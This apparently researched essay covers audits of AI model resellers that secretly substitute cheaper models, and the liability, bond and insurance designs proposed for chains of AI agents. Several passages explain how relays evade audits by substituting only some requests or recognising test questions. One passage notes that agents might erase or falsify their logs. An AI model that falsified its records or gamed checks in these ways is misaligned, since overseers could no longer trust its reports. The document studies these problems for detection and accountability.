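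Suppose a reseller charges $11 for a batch of requests that costs it $10 to run on the promised model and $1 on a weaker one. Its profit is $1 if it uses the promised model and $10 if it substitutes the weaker one. Both models often give the same answer to an easy question, so a single reply rarely exposes the swap. Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, tested ten commercial services and found undisclosed model substitutions, bills that didn't match published prices, and poor memory of earlier parts of a conversation.

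### Comparing answers with the official model

Even a genuine model can answer the same question differently each time, so auditors usually repeat their questions and compare the overall pattern of answers. For example, each language model tends to favor particular numbers when asked for a random one. Suppose the official model picks 7 in 35 of 50 attempts and the relay's model picks it in 15 of 50. If both were the same model with the same settings, a gap that large would arise by chance in fewer than one in 10,000 audits.

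Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, built an audit from five questions about numbers, letters or colors. The audit takes 250 requests to the relay and cost at most five cents for the four models they priced. It detected most substitutions among 16 models. But it tests only whether the two sellers' answers follow the same pattern, so a relay that serves the right model with different settings or extra instructions can also fail.

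### Seventeen services used in 187 papers

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, studied "shadow APIs", relays that sell access to AI models in regions the model companies don't serve, without disclosing their suppliers. They searched researchers' published code and found 17 such services used in 187 academic papers. Individuals without a verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17, and four services had shut down by the time of writing. A cheated customer might have nobody to collect from, like the loan buyers left with claims against bankrupt lenders.

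In late 2025, they tested three popular services in depth, with eight models at each. Of the 24 endpoints (pairs of service and model), 11 (45.83%) failed a fingerprint check, which sends a set of questions and finds the known model whose answers are most similar. At two services, the answers sold as GPT-5 most resembled those of GLM-4-9B, a small open model. At two, the answers sold as DeepSeek's reasoning model resembled those of its cheaper non-reasoning model.

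Some of these results are odd, though. In four of the 11 failures, the closest match was a newer or larger model than the one ordered, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini, which wouldn't normally save a relay money. The supposed GLM-4-9B endpoints also scored only two to eight percentage points below the official GPT-5 on competition mathematics, a much smaller drop than such a weak model should produce.

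The largest fall in quality came from endpoints that passed the fingerprint check. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.82% of medical exam questions correctly through the official service and about 37% through each of the three relays. The other two models tested on these questions lost much less accuracy. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the relays served the real Gemini model but cut back its reasoning to save money, though they couldn't confirm this. Because the three relays scored almost the same, they may also share a supplier or setting.

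### Honest relays that fail the test

The interpretation of the 45.83% figure depends on how often the fingerprint check flags an honest relay. When Zhang and colleagues tested the check on endpoints they had set up themselves, it flagged 3% of honest trials and missed 5% of substitutions. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same method, LLMmap, flagged five of 16 honest endpoints. At that rate, it would flag seven or eight of 24 honest endpoints on average, and 11 or more about one time in ten. At a rate of 3%, it would flag fewer than one on average.

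In their own method, Fang and colleagues ask for obscure numerical facts that the official model answers the same way each time, rightly or wrongly. Its repeated mistakes help identify it because other models seldom make the same ones. The method detected all 155 substitutions in which they replaced the official model with one in the same or a lower price tier, and it flagged none of the 16 endpoints that served the official model.

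They then compared it with rival methods on five models, using six set-ups that varied the instructions, settings and supporting text as honest relays might. The table includes MET, which compares text samples from two endpoints, and IRIS, which uses prompts for random numbers and strings. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) introduced IRIS.

| Method | Honest endpoints flagged in ordinary tests | Honest trials flagged across the six set-ups | Substitutions caught across the six set-ups |
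|---|---|---|---|
| KBF | 0 of 16 | 0 of 30 | 60 of 60 |
| IRIS | 4 of 16 | 6 of 30 | 48 of 60 |
| LLMmap | 5 of 16 | 19 of 30 | 46 of 60 |
| MET | 1 of 16 | 29 of 30 | 60 of 60 |

MET caught every substitution but also flagged almost every honest endpoint, so its results were nearly useless in these conditions. KBF's designers ran this comparison, so it may favor their method. IRIS's own designers report a false-alarm rate of 1.7%.

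Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AgentProv*, found a similar weakness in MET. They added a system prompt, a standing instruction that the user doesn't see, to five models and changed nothing else. MET flagged 10 of the 15 trials as substitutions. A system prompt of a single space was enough to trigger a flag for three of the five models. Their own test, which compares the tools a model picks when several would do the same job, flagged one of the 15 trials. It also found no discrepancy in nine OpenAI models resold by OpenRouter, so a middleman doesn't always deliver something different.

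### Twenty relays tested twice

Wu and colleagues tested 20 relays that sold GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or both. For each model, they chose 25 questions that it could answer and at least two of three cheaper models could not, and asked each question five times. Seven of the ten relays charging less than the official price gave answers that differed significantly from the official service's for at least one model, compared with two of the ten charging the same or more. If price made no difference, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 7% of the time (p = 0.07), so the result is only suggestive. The differences varied in size. One relay's Opus 5 answers were correct 41% of the time, compared with 100% for the official service, while another relay whose answers differed significantly scored 94%, compared with 99%.

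A low price seems to be a warning sign, but a high price doesn't guarantee that a model will pass an audit. Fang and colleagues compared low-priced and higher-priced versions of Claude Opus 4.6 on seven platforms that sold both. The low-priced version failed their audit on five platforms, and the higher-priced version failed on one. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the low-priced version failed on two platforms and the higher-priced version on one. Zhang and colleagues found no relationship between price and lost accuracy, but they had only 24 endpoints from three services.

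None of these samples was random, so the results can't show what share of all relays substitute models. Wu and colleagues included only relays that had an English website and accepted cards or PayPal, and they enlarged their sample after a pilot study of cheap relays. Zhang and colleagues picked popular services that sold many models.

When Wu and colleagues repeated their tests 11 to 18 days later, five of the 35 relay–model pairs went from failing to passing and two went from passing to failing. Three of the five had shown only small differences the first time. One relay charging the official price went from matching the official Astra to scoring 25 percentage points below it. It sometimes answered that the 2025 Nobel Prize in Literature had not yet been awarded, and at other times answered the same question correctly. This would make sense if the relay had begun sending part of its traffic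 to an older model.

The bills were also hard to verify. For identical requests, five relays reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official service did. On one question the official count was 36, and three relays reported more than 4,400. The relays may have added hidden instructions or inflated the count. The researchers could check their account balance at one of the three, and it showed that they had paid for the extra tokens. At that relay's prices, the input for the question cost about 17 times as much as 36 tokens would have. The relay charged its advertised rates, so a customer who checked only the price per token would have found nothing wrong.

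Four relays also returned attempts to use tools the researchers had switched off, but a review of 3,332 answers to coding and setup questions did not confirm any malicious additions.

### When a relay substitutes only some requests

A relay can reduce its chance of being caught by using a cheap substitute model for only some requests. Suppose the official model answers 95% of an auditor's questions correctly and the substitute answers 55%. A relay that always substitutes scores 55%, which an auditor would notice after a few dozen questions, but one that substitutes a tenth of the time scores 91%. Over 100 questions, the official model's score typically varies by about two points, so a four-point gap could easily be luck. If the relay halves the share it substitutes, the gap also halves, and the auditor needs about four times as many questions to detect it.

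The auditor's job is easier if the substitute gives answers that the official model practically never gives, because one such answer is enough to reveal the substitution. If every substituted answer were of this kind, 29 requests would have a 95% chance of exposing a relay that substituted 10% of the time, and 59 requests would do the same at 5%, so halving the substituted share only doubles the number of requests needed. Zhang, Zhang and Qin proved versions of both results. With 80 requests, IRIS detected 30% substitution 85% of the time on average, counting only the 218 of 272 model pairs that were reasonably easy to tell apart. Closely related models were among the hardest to distinguish.

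Wu and colleagues measured the same problem by mixing real answers from official and cheaper models. The table shows how often their test noticed.

| Model ordered, and its substitute | 10% substituted | 25% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 94% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5, GPT-6 Luna | 2% | 54% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
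| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6 Luna | 0% | 4% | 78% | 100% |

A relay that replaced a quarter of its Astra answers with Luna's would therefore pass 96% of these audits. Luna is hard to detect partly because its knowledge is more recent than Astra's. The true detection rates may be even lower, because the researchers chose their questions using answers from the same substitutes.

If the model's weights are public, an auditor can do better by running the model and calculating how likely it was to produce each answer. In *API-TAIL*, Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) first adjust for settings that shift all the answers together, then count the answers that remain very unlikely. With 200 requests, they detected a substitute model 99% of the time in the median of 16 tests when it produced 10% of the answers, and about 55% of the time when it produced 5%. Their false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% at each of 26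 honest endpoints. But in one test, where the substitute was the previous version of the same model, they detected it at most 7% of the time, even when it produced a quarter of the answers. Outside auditors can't use the method on models whose weights are secret, such as Astra and Opus 5.

A relay might also recognize the test questions and send only those to the real model. Repeating the test would then never reveal what ordinary customers receive.

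### Misdescription and screening

A relay that sells one model under another's name misdescribes its product, much as some mortgage sellers listed an investment property as the borrower's home. An outside record can expose either error, but the official model's answers are weaker evidence than a property deed, because an unusual system prompt can make the same model look like a different one. Even a convincing fingerprint match doesn't show that the relay meant to deceive, since a relay deceived by its own supplier would return the same answers as one that substituted the model itself. Signed records from the model's developer could help establish which model ran, but ordinary relays don't provide them.

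These audits don't test the other main claim about mortgages, that lenders screened borrowers less because someone else would bear the loss. They didn't measure whether relays check their suppliers, or whether relays would check more if they had to compensate customers. The drop in Gemini's medical scores might reflect cost-cutting at the buyer's expense, but reducing a model's reasoning is different from failing to check its work.

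Reselling a model is also simpler than hiring an agent. An auditor can compare a relay's answers with the official model's, but has no such reference for a hotel booking, because two honest specialist agents might choose different hotels. Each agent decides how to do the job and whether to check the dates. To test for reduced screening, researchers could compare how often the same operator checks the dates when it pays for mistakes and when the traveler does. They would need the operator's logs to see which bookings it had checked.

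## Which conditions of the mortgage failure hold for AI agents

Without such a test, the best guide is whether the conditions that weakened checking in the mortgage chain also exist in chains of agents. Five mattered most: the party that could check a loan did not bear the loss, nobody could see whether it had checked, buyers relied on a summary, losses appeared late, and many loans failed for the same reason. All five can hold for AI agents, but mainly when the work passes between companies and is hard to verify. Few agents seem to do such work so far.

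### How long the chains are

Most deployed chains appear to be short. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) drew on 20 case studies and surveys of 86 deployed systems. It found that 92.5% of agents served people rather than other software, about half served the company's own employees, and 68% took fewer than ten steps before a person stepped in. A step can be a single action, such as a search, so one agent can take ten steps without involving another.

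Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues consulted marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and startups in mid-2026 for *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), a framework written for the Australian government. Few had deliberately built systems of connected agents. The main exception was coding, where one agent starts several others to work on parts of a job. The consultations covered only a selection of firms, but their findings agree with the survey's.

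A short chain of agents can still involve several companies. Many firms buy their agents from specialist suppliers, and 17 of the 20 case studies in *Measuring Agents in Production* used closed models, mostly from outside developers. Agents that hire strangers' agents are much harder to find. Google's Agent2Agent protocol, released in April 2025, lets a company publish a "card" describing what its agent can do, so that other agents can find it. *We Have All the Cards* (Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales, 2026) found 310 public cards in a probe of 36.1 million internet domains. Companies can also share cards privately, so 310 is a minimum.

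Total payments between agents are also smaller than they look. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) counted 136.7 million payments over 280 days on one blockchain through x402, a system that lets software pay for online services. About 85% were fictitious or stayed within a group of linked accounts. The independent payments were worth between $188,000 and $20.3 million, or at most about $72,000 a day. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (2026), which used a shorter list of payment processors, counted only 11.64 million payments on the same blockchain, worth $639,049.

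These figures suggest that the trip that crosses four companies is still unusual, though none of them measures the number of links in a typical task. The mortgage precedent therefore seems more useful as a warning about where agents are heading than as a description of most agents today.

### Who bears the loss

The first condition holds by default when agents work across companies. If the specialist agent books the wrong week, the traveler loses $900, while the agent's operator loses at most a fee and a customer. Competition adds to the problem because, as Tomašev and colleagues warn, agents can beat their rivals on price and speed by skipping expensive checks. If an operator earns ten cents on a booking and spends five of them on a check, it keeps five cents. A rival that skips the check can charge four cents less and keep six.

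The condition does not hold when one company runs every agent and uses the result itself, as with many internal tools, because that company bears any loss and can inspect each agent's work. Its staff may still neglect checks if the company rewards them for volume, as the bank in Agarwal and Ben-David's study did, but the company has good reason to notice the neglect.

Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, doubts that incentives are the right focus. Pay and penalties don't motivate software that values neither money nor freedom, and an AI agent often fails from incompetence rather than disloyalty. Programming it to care about its own money would create the conflict of interest that agency law tries to prevent. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, suggest that designers could build agents with no inclination to shirk, which would make some monitoring unnecessary.

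These arguments apply to the software, not to the company that decides how much to spend on checking. Kolt's point about competence is harder to answer, because a larger stake can make an operator spend more on checking but won't help if its agent can't tell a good answer from a bad one.

An agent also owns nothing that a court could seize. Hadfield and Koh note that no general system exists for identifying and registering agents, so a user several links away may not know which company to pursue. Tomašev and colleagues propose "liability firebreaks", points in the chain where an agent must either accept liability for everything further down or stop and ask the user for new authority. A firebreak would move the loss closer to the party that can check, provided that a company able to pay were liable for the agent.

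The biggest difference from mortgages is that nobody pools the losses from agents' mistakes and sells them to investors. New Century could keep lending as long as investors wanted more loans. A careless AI travel agent has to find travelers willing to pay it, and each of them knows when a trip has gone wrong. No tranches absorb the early losses unnoticed, and no CDOs buy the slices that nobody else wants. Bad work can still spread, but only if customers fail to notice it or can't go elsewhere.

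### Whether anyone can see the checking

An investor in 2006 could not find out whether anyone had phoned the borrower's employer. When an AI agent checks a reservation, software can record the request and the reply automatically. *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) tested logging at a gateway, which an agent's calls to outside tools pass through, as a way to reconstruct which agent had delegated what. The tests used synthetic workloads with one to four levels of delegation, so they show that the method can work but not how well it works in real commercial chains.

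A client can catch skipped checks without reading every log. If an operator always skips the date check, a client that reads one log in 100 at random has a 95% chance of catching it within 300 bookings. Sampling loan files revealed less, because when a file had no record of a phone call, a reader couldn't tell whether nobody had made the call or nobody had written it down.

The logs are difficult to get from other companies. Agent2Agent relies on what *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* (2026) calls "opaque execution", in which agents exchange tasks and results without revealing how they work. This suits companies that want to cooperate while keeping their methods private, but it makes failures hard to diagnose when the client can see only the task's status.

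Tomašev and colleagues describe a chain in which A hires B and B hires C. A has no contract with C, B may not want A to know who its supplier is, and the logs may contain trade secrets or personal data. The researchers therefore suggest that B monitor C and send A an attestation, a signed report that might give C's work a quality score of 0.87. A then has to trust B's checking, perhaps because an outside body has certified it.

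A signature shows who sent a report and that nobody has altered it since, but the report can still be wrong. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues point out that an agent's card can likewise have a valid signature but make false claims about what the agent can do. Cryptographic proofs can also show, without exposing the data, that an agent ran an agreed calculation correctly. They help with the date check if the contract specifies it, but they can't show that the contract includes the right checks.

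Logs are also little use if nobody reads them. Kolt argues that it will be expensive to monitor agents that work at great speed and scale, and that AI monitors have the same weaknesses as the agents they monitor. Hadfield and Koh add that agents might erase or falsify their records. A log kept by the hotel or an independent gateway is therefore better evidence than one kept by the operator. A record of what an agent did is better evidence than its explanation, since a model's stated reasoning doesn't always match how it reached its answer.

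So the second condition is much easier to remove than it was for mortgages, but only if clients insist on the logs before they hire. As with repurchase claims, a large regular client can do this more easily than a single traveler.

### What each link passes on

Agents also rely on one another's summaries. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) studied more than 2,500 runs in which agents worked for different people or organizations, each with its own private documents and tools. Some agents reran calculations, but none went back to a source to check another agent's factual claim. One lead agent accepted website text quoted by another agent, then reported "Four distinct outlets, zero contradictions". Another said that nobody had provided an expert's report, but it had never contacted the agent that had the report.

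In some scenarios only one agent could reach the web, so the others couldn't have repeated its search. The researchers built the scenarios to expose failures, so the runs don't show how often commercial agents accept false claims. But the runs cover several leading models and eight kinds of work, including law, customer records and contract negotiation, and the agents did no rechecking. Shekkizhar and colleagues conclude that such a system is only as reliable as its least reliable member unless the protocol carries out the check.

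They also found that an outsider who hasn't seen the logs can't tell an honest mistake about a missing document from a deliberate lie. Economists faced the same problem with second mortgages that were missing from investors' data.

But agents don't have to compress what they know into a spreadsheet row. In the customer-facing systems that Reid and colleagues describe, one agent usually hands the task to another once and passes on the entire original request, so the second agent would learn about the traveler's bad knee. In a longer chain, she might not want four companies to have her medical details, so the assistant would have a good reason to leave out something the hotel specialist needs to know.

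Rechecking an agent's work is also cheaper than rechecking a mortgage was. A second agent can open a hotel reservation and read the dates for a few cents, while reviewing a mortgage again meant paying someone to go through the file and perhaps order another appraisal.

### When a failure shows

Rechecking helps more on some tasks than on others. Reid and colleagues contrast software, where programs can test the output and errors surface quickly, with law, where a qualified person has to assess it. Long-term planning is even harder to check, because nobody knows the best plan and early errors affect every later step. *Measuring Agents in Production* found that teams using agents for insurance approvals learned of mistakes only through later financial losses or delays for patients. The table includes these cases and the hotel booking.

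| Task | A good check | When a fault shows if nobody checks |
|---|---|---|
| Code with thorough tests | Run the tests | Often within minutes of use |
| Hotel booking | Compare the reservation with the calendar | On arrival, perhaps months later |
| Legal research | Ask a qualified lawyer to review it | When an opponent or a judge finds the error |
| Insurance approval for treatment | Ask an expert to review the file | When someone loses money or a patient has to wait |

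A late loss need not be a problem if the mistake is easy to find early. In the hotel booking, the traveler may not discover the mistake until she arrives, but anyone can find it in seconds on the day of the booking. The mortgage precedent best fits tasks such as legal research and insurance approvals, where losses come late and checks are expensive, as they were with mortgages.

Even a short delay in finding a fault can do harm when agents work quickly. If an operator handles 1,000 jobs a day and a fault causes errors in 1% of them, it affects ten jobs if it takes a day to show and 900 if it takes 90 days. Early discovery can't undo some harms, such as sending private records to the wrong person.

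Tomašev and colleagues recommend splitting a task until the client can verify each piece, before delegating any of them. This could turn some laborious checks into several easy ones. It works less well when the pieces are sound but don't fit together, as when the teams of agents in the sepsis experiment failed to test the finished program. Today, the usual substitute is human review. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, 74% of the teams that described how they evaluated their agents relied on people to validate the output. That protects users now, but companies will be tempted to cut it back as agents take on more work.

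### Errors that many agents share

Checking an agent's work with a second model helps less if both make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often chose the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models did so more often. Two models with no publicly stated connection gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong.

The pattern also appears in specialist work. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though for 98.4% of the questions at least one model had the right answer. If 15 models were each right 75% of the time and their errors were independent, a majority vote would be right about 98% of the time.

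*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found signs that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Anthropic's Claude models share confident errors on hard science questions, though its 46 questions were too few to rule out chance. Using a checker from a different developer may therefore help less than a client would expect.

*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) measures how often two models give the same wrong answer, as a share of the cases in which at least one of them is wrong. If two models each get ten jobs in 100 wrong and their errors are independent, both fail on about one job, and comparing their answers exposes nearly every mistake. If they instead give the same wrong answer on six jobs, the measure is six out of 14, or 43%, and the comparison misses those six mistakes.

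Shared errors also harm many users at once. Suppose 100 booking services each fail on 2% of days. If they fail independently, more than ten will fail together on fewer than one day in 100,000. If they all run on one model and its faults cause the failures, all 100 will fail together on one day in 50. The average number of failures is the same in both cases. The BBB slices inside a CDO were also prone to failing together.

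In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026), who work for the Federal Reserve but write in their own names, model this idea mathematically. In their model, when a group of agents shares an AI model, the group's worst-case losses have a minimum size. Adding more agents doesn't lower that minimum and monitoring doesn't remove it, so they recommend limiting dependence on any one AI model in advance. Their numbers are illustrative, and nobody has yet calibrated their model to real deployments.

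This condition is probably the hardest to remove. A bigger stake in the outcome does little to correct a mistake that everyone shares, as with the belief that house prices would keep rising. Using several models reduces the risk but, on the evidence above, doesn't eliminate it. Checks against the outside world are more reliable where they exist. Two models may both misread an ambiguous email and choose the wrong week for a conference, but the conference's website will still give the right dates.

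## Bonds, liability and insurance for chains of AI agents

Risk retention can't be copied directly from mortgages, because the operator of a hired AI agent sells work rather than loans. The client can hold back payment until the work has proved sound, or the operator can post a bond or accept liability for the first part of any loss. By late 2026 researchers had proposed detailed versions of these remedies, but the payment systems then available mostly recorded what a user had authorized and did not specify who should pay for bad work.

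### The smallest bond that deters

Suppose an operator saves $0.50 on each job by skipping a check, and the client has a 10% chance of finding out and taking the bond. Skipping the check then costs the operator a tenth of the bond on average, so the bond has to be at least $5. In general, the smallest bond that deters is

saving from skipping the check / chance of detection.

If the chance of detection falls to 1%, the bond rises to $50, and at 0.1% it reaches $500. Few operators would post that much for a job worth a few dollars.

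An operator that runs the check can also lose its bond, because careful work sometimes goes wrong. The size of the bond therefore has to depend on how much more likely a careless operator is to lose it. If the chance of losing it is 10% without the check and 4% with it, the difference is six percentage points and the bond has to be $8.33. The careful operator then forfeits an average of 33 cents a job, which it will probably add to its price.

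In the hotel example, a five-cent check cuts the chance of a wrong booking from 2% to 1%. If the operator forfeits its bond for every wrong booking, the smallest bond that makes the check worthwhile is five cents divided by the one-percentage-point reduction, which is again $5. This is Holmstrom and Tirole's minimum reward for a monitor, with a penalty for failure in place of a reward for success. The room costs $900, so a bond large enough to make the operator careful may still leave the traveler almost uncompensated.

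Withholding the fee works the same way, but the client can't withhold more than the fee. If an operator earns ten cents on a booking, and skipping the check makes it lose that fee one percentage point more often, it loses a tenth of a cent on average and saves five cents.

A promise to pay damages is weaker than a bond because the operator may not have the money. If an operator promises $5 but has a 50% chance of being solvent when the claim arrives, and a 10% chance of being caught skipping a 50-cent check, then skipping it costs 25 cents on average. The operator does better to skip the check. The promise would have to be $10 for the average loss to match the cost of the check. If the operator has only $2 to lose per job, no promise is large enough to make the check worthwhile. Many mortgage lenders' promises to buy back loans became worthless because the lenders were insolvent.

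Each job also needs its own bond. If one $5 bond covers 1,000 jobs, an operator that skips every check saves $500 and loses at most $5. But if faults take 90 days to show, an operator that makes 1,000 bookings a day must keep $450,000 tied up in separate bonds. If that money costs it 10% a year, the bond adds about 12 cents to each booking, more than twice the cost of the check. The traveler still gains, because the check saves her $9 on average, but a new operator may not be able to raise $450,000.

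Faster detection greatly reduces the money an operator must tie up in bonds. Suppose the client reads one log in 100 on the day of the booking, and the log shows whether the operator ran the check. The chance of detection is still 1% and the bond is still $5 per booking, but the client can release each bond the next day, so the operator needs only about $5,000 at a time.

### Passing a loss down the chain

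The user has a contract with the first company in the chain, but the last company may be at fault. Tomašev and colleagues propose that liability follow the contracts. The specialist agent is responsible to the orchestrator, and the orchestrator is responsible to the assistant for the whole task, including the part it delegated. The orchestrator delivers its result with the specialist's signed attestation, and the assistant checks both the orchestrator's own work and whether the orchestrator properly checked the specialist's. If the room booked for a traveler is wrong, the traveler claims from the assistant's company, which claims from the orchestrator's, which claims from the specialist's.

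Mortgage warranties were meant to work the same way, with the trust claiming from the sponsor and the sponsor from the lender. Any claim in the chain can fail. If each of the traveler's three claims has an 80% chance of success, the specialist pays in only about 51% of cases, so its liability would have to be nearly twice as large to have the same effect as if every claim succeeded.

Tomašev and colleagues also propose that each agent place a stake in escrow before starting work. The system treats the work as sound unless the client objects within a set dispute period and posts a matching bond. If software can't resolve the dispute, a panel of human experts or AI agents decides whether the agent gets its stake back. An error discovered after the period ends affects only the agent's reputation.

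The matching bond discourages frivolous complaints, but it may discourage honest ones too. Suppose each side stakes $5 and the winner takes both sums. A client then expects to gain only if its chance of winning is better than even. If half the clients with good complaints stay silent, the chance of detection halves and the operator's bond has to double. The client's matching bond doubles too, which may discourage more of them from complaining. The length of the dispute period matters just as much. A traveler who books three months ahead and discovers the mistake on arrival is too late to complain under a 30-day period, but a four-month period ties up the operator's money for longer.

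Tomašev and colleagues think it unreasonable to expect a user to audit distant agents in a long chain, so they add liability firebreaks, where an agent must either accept the liability or ask the user for new authority. If a company accepts liability for its agent's booking of a $900 room, and there is a 2% chance of error, it can expect to pay $18 per booking. It will either pass that cost on to the user or make its specialist run the five-cent check, which cuts the expected loss to $9.

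Asking for new authority is cheaper for the company but could be abused. An assistant might ask the traveler to approve every step and then treat each approval as her acceptance of the risk. Tomašev and colleagues warn that people who get too many requests start approving them without thinking, and that a person with no real control can end up in a chain just to take the blame. A firebreak protects the user only if she can understand what she is approving.

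*The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (Baxi, 2026) proposes combining liability for a hired agent with certification. An agent could delegate a task only to another agent that had passed tests for the task's level of risk. The delegating agent would be liable for the second agent's violations, which would also go on the delegating agent's record. A chain would have the rating of its lowest-rated member. Certificates would count for less as they aged, and auditors would retest agents at random.

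This might keep plainly unsuitable agents out of risky work. But a certificate describes an agent in general, much as a credit rating summarized a pool of loans, and can't show whether the operator ran the date check on this booking. The lowest rating also doesn't reflect the length of the chain. If three agents each do their part correctly 99% of the time, and their errors are independent, the chain fails on about 3% of jobs. Baxi's design covers only tasks whose requirements a machine can verify, so it leaves out much of the work most like mortgages.

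### Which company should bear the loss

Making the orchestrator's company pay is convenient for the user, who may not know that any other company took part. Gabison and Xian object that if only the orchestrator is liable, the sub-agents have no incentive to improve. An orchestrator's company that has to pay for wrong bookings could still demand a bond from the sub-agent's company or hire a different one, but not if it doesn't know which sub-agent made the mistake, or if the supplier is too important to refuse. Gabison and Xian therefore recommend contracts that settle each company's liability in advance.

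Without such contracts, the outcome under US law is hard to predict. If a court treats an agent as a product, anyone it harms may be able to claim against any company in the supply chain, usually without proving carelessness. If the court treats it as a service, liability usually depends on whether the provider took reasonable care. A company may also be liable for an agent it closely controls, but not for an independent contractor. Much of this law concerns harm to third parties, so a traveler whose only loss is $900 would probably have to rely on her contract.

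When courts can't separate the companies' contributions to a loss, they may hold each company liable for all of it, a rule called joint and several liability. If the specialist's and orchestrator's companies are insolvent, the assistant's company pays the whole $900, even if it did nothing wrong. The rule helps the victim and gives large companies a reason to vet their partners. It does less to deter a small operator with few assets, because it can save money on every job and leave the largest claims to others.

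Even when a fault is traced to one company, that company shouldn't necessarily pay for the whole loss. In *Managing cascading disruptions through optimal liability assignment*, Gudmundsson, Hougaard and Sethuraman (2024) model a supply chain in which one firm's failure makes every later firm fail too. Each firm decides how much to spend on reliability before anyone knows who will fail. They prove that the most efficient rules always leave some of the loss with later firms, because those firms might have failed anyway.

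Suppose the first firm's failure costs the second firm $100 and the final customer $900, and the second firm would have failed 20% of the time anyway. Preventing the first failure saves only $820 on average, the $100 plus 80% of the $900. An efficient rule therefore charges the first firm $820 and the second firm $180. If the first firm had to pay the full $1,000, it would spend too much on precautions. This waste can grow without limit in longer chains where most of the loss falls at the end.

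In this model, a later firm can't catch an earlier firm's mistake, but an orchestrator can often catch an earlier agent's mistake by opening the reservation and checking the dates. This is another reason to leave part of the loss with the orchestrator.

### Escrow, collateral and an underwriter

*Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed proposal for handling the money. Its Agentic Risk Standard separates jobs in which the client risks only the fee from jobs in which the agent also handles the client's money. For the first kind, such as making slides, an escrow account holds the fee until an evaluator accepts the work. For the second kind, an underwriter can promise to cover losses in return for a premium, and can require the operator to post collateral.

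In one example, a user named Andy wants to exchange $10 for Canadian dollars. The operator asks for a $2 fee, which goes into escrow. The underwriter charges Andy a 20-cent premium and requires $1 in collateral from the operator. Once both have paid, the system releases the $10 and the agent makes the exchange. An evaluator then compares the bank's receipt with the signed agreement. If the exchange is correct, the operator receives its fee and gets its collateral back. If it fails in a way the policy covers, Andy gets his fee back and can claim his loss up to the policy's limit. If the operator refuses to post collateral, Andy can cancel or proceed at his own risk.

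The operator could lose $3 here, its fee plus its collateral. If it has a 10% chance of being caught, that would deter it from skipping any check that costs less than 30 cents. If a failure lost the full $10 and the policy covered all of it, the underwriter would pay $9 after taking the collateral. A 20-cent premium therefore covers the underwriter's losses only if such failures happen less than about 2.2% of the time. Unlike a rating agency, the underwriter loses its own money when it misjudges the risk.

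Hua and colleagues tested the standard in a simulation of 5,000 jobs with an average failure rate of 15%. When the underwriter knew every agent's true risk and set premiums equal to its expected losses, users bought cover for about 45% of jobs and their losses fell by 61%. The underwriter lost $1,412, which may have been bad luck, since it should break even on average at that price. A real underwriter would need to charge a margin to survive such losses. When the simulated underwriter doubled the premium, users bought cover for only 13% of jobs and their losses fell by 24%.

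The underwriter did worst when it failed to notice any risk. It then priced its cover so low that users bought it for 82% of jobs, and it lost $67,483. Hua and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle is estimating the risk, not moving the money.

The simulation doesn't test whether collateral makes operators more careful, because each agent's chance of failure stayed the same whatever it had at stake. Failures fell by 12% to 23%, depending on the premium, because some jobs never went ahead. Hua and colleagues assumed that 90% of operators would post very small collateral and 10% would post collateral equal to the full sum at risk. That is a guess, though a reasonable one for small companies short of cash.

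An outside guarantor could post the bond for a small operator, as surety companies do for building contractors. This would help new operators enter the market, but they would have little to lose unless the guarantor could recover the money from them or charge them more next time. Costly guarantees could also leave poorer users relying on unchecked work. Tomašev and colleagues fear that safety will become a luxury good in this way, and want a minimum level of reliability for everyone. They also propose compulsory checks for some tasks, such as financial transactions, so that operators can't win customers by skipping the checks.

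### Insurance for operators

Insurance can pay the traveler far more than a $5 bond, but it can also remove the operator's reason to be careful. If an insurer covers the full $900 and charges every operator the same premium, an operator gains five cents by skipping the date check. A deductible, the part of each loss that the policyholder pays before the insurer pays anything, restores that reason. In the hotel example, a deductible of $5 is enough, by the same calculation as for the bond. The operator then bears the first $5 of the loss, like the holder of a first-loss slice, and the insurer, with $895 at stake, has its own reason to inspect the operator.

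In mid-2026 few insurers were pricing the risk this way. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that most insurance of AI agents was "silent coverage", in which older cyber and liability policies happened to cover agents' mistakes without charging for them. Some insurers had begun to exclude these losses, and the policies that explicitly covered them were new and inconsistent. Trout works for an AI insurance company, which would benefit from a larger market, but several of the report's contributors work for established insurers that carry the unpriced risk.

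Trout and colleagues think policies with limits in the billions of dollars are possible by 2030 if insurers share data on incidents and agree on standards. Because agents change so quickly, past claims are a poor guide to prices, so they recommend testing each agent directly and basing the premium on its scores. Operators whose agents did well would pay less. An operator might run more checks during the test than afterward, but regularly inspecting the operator's logs would make that harder.

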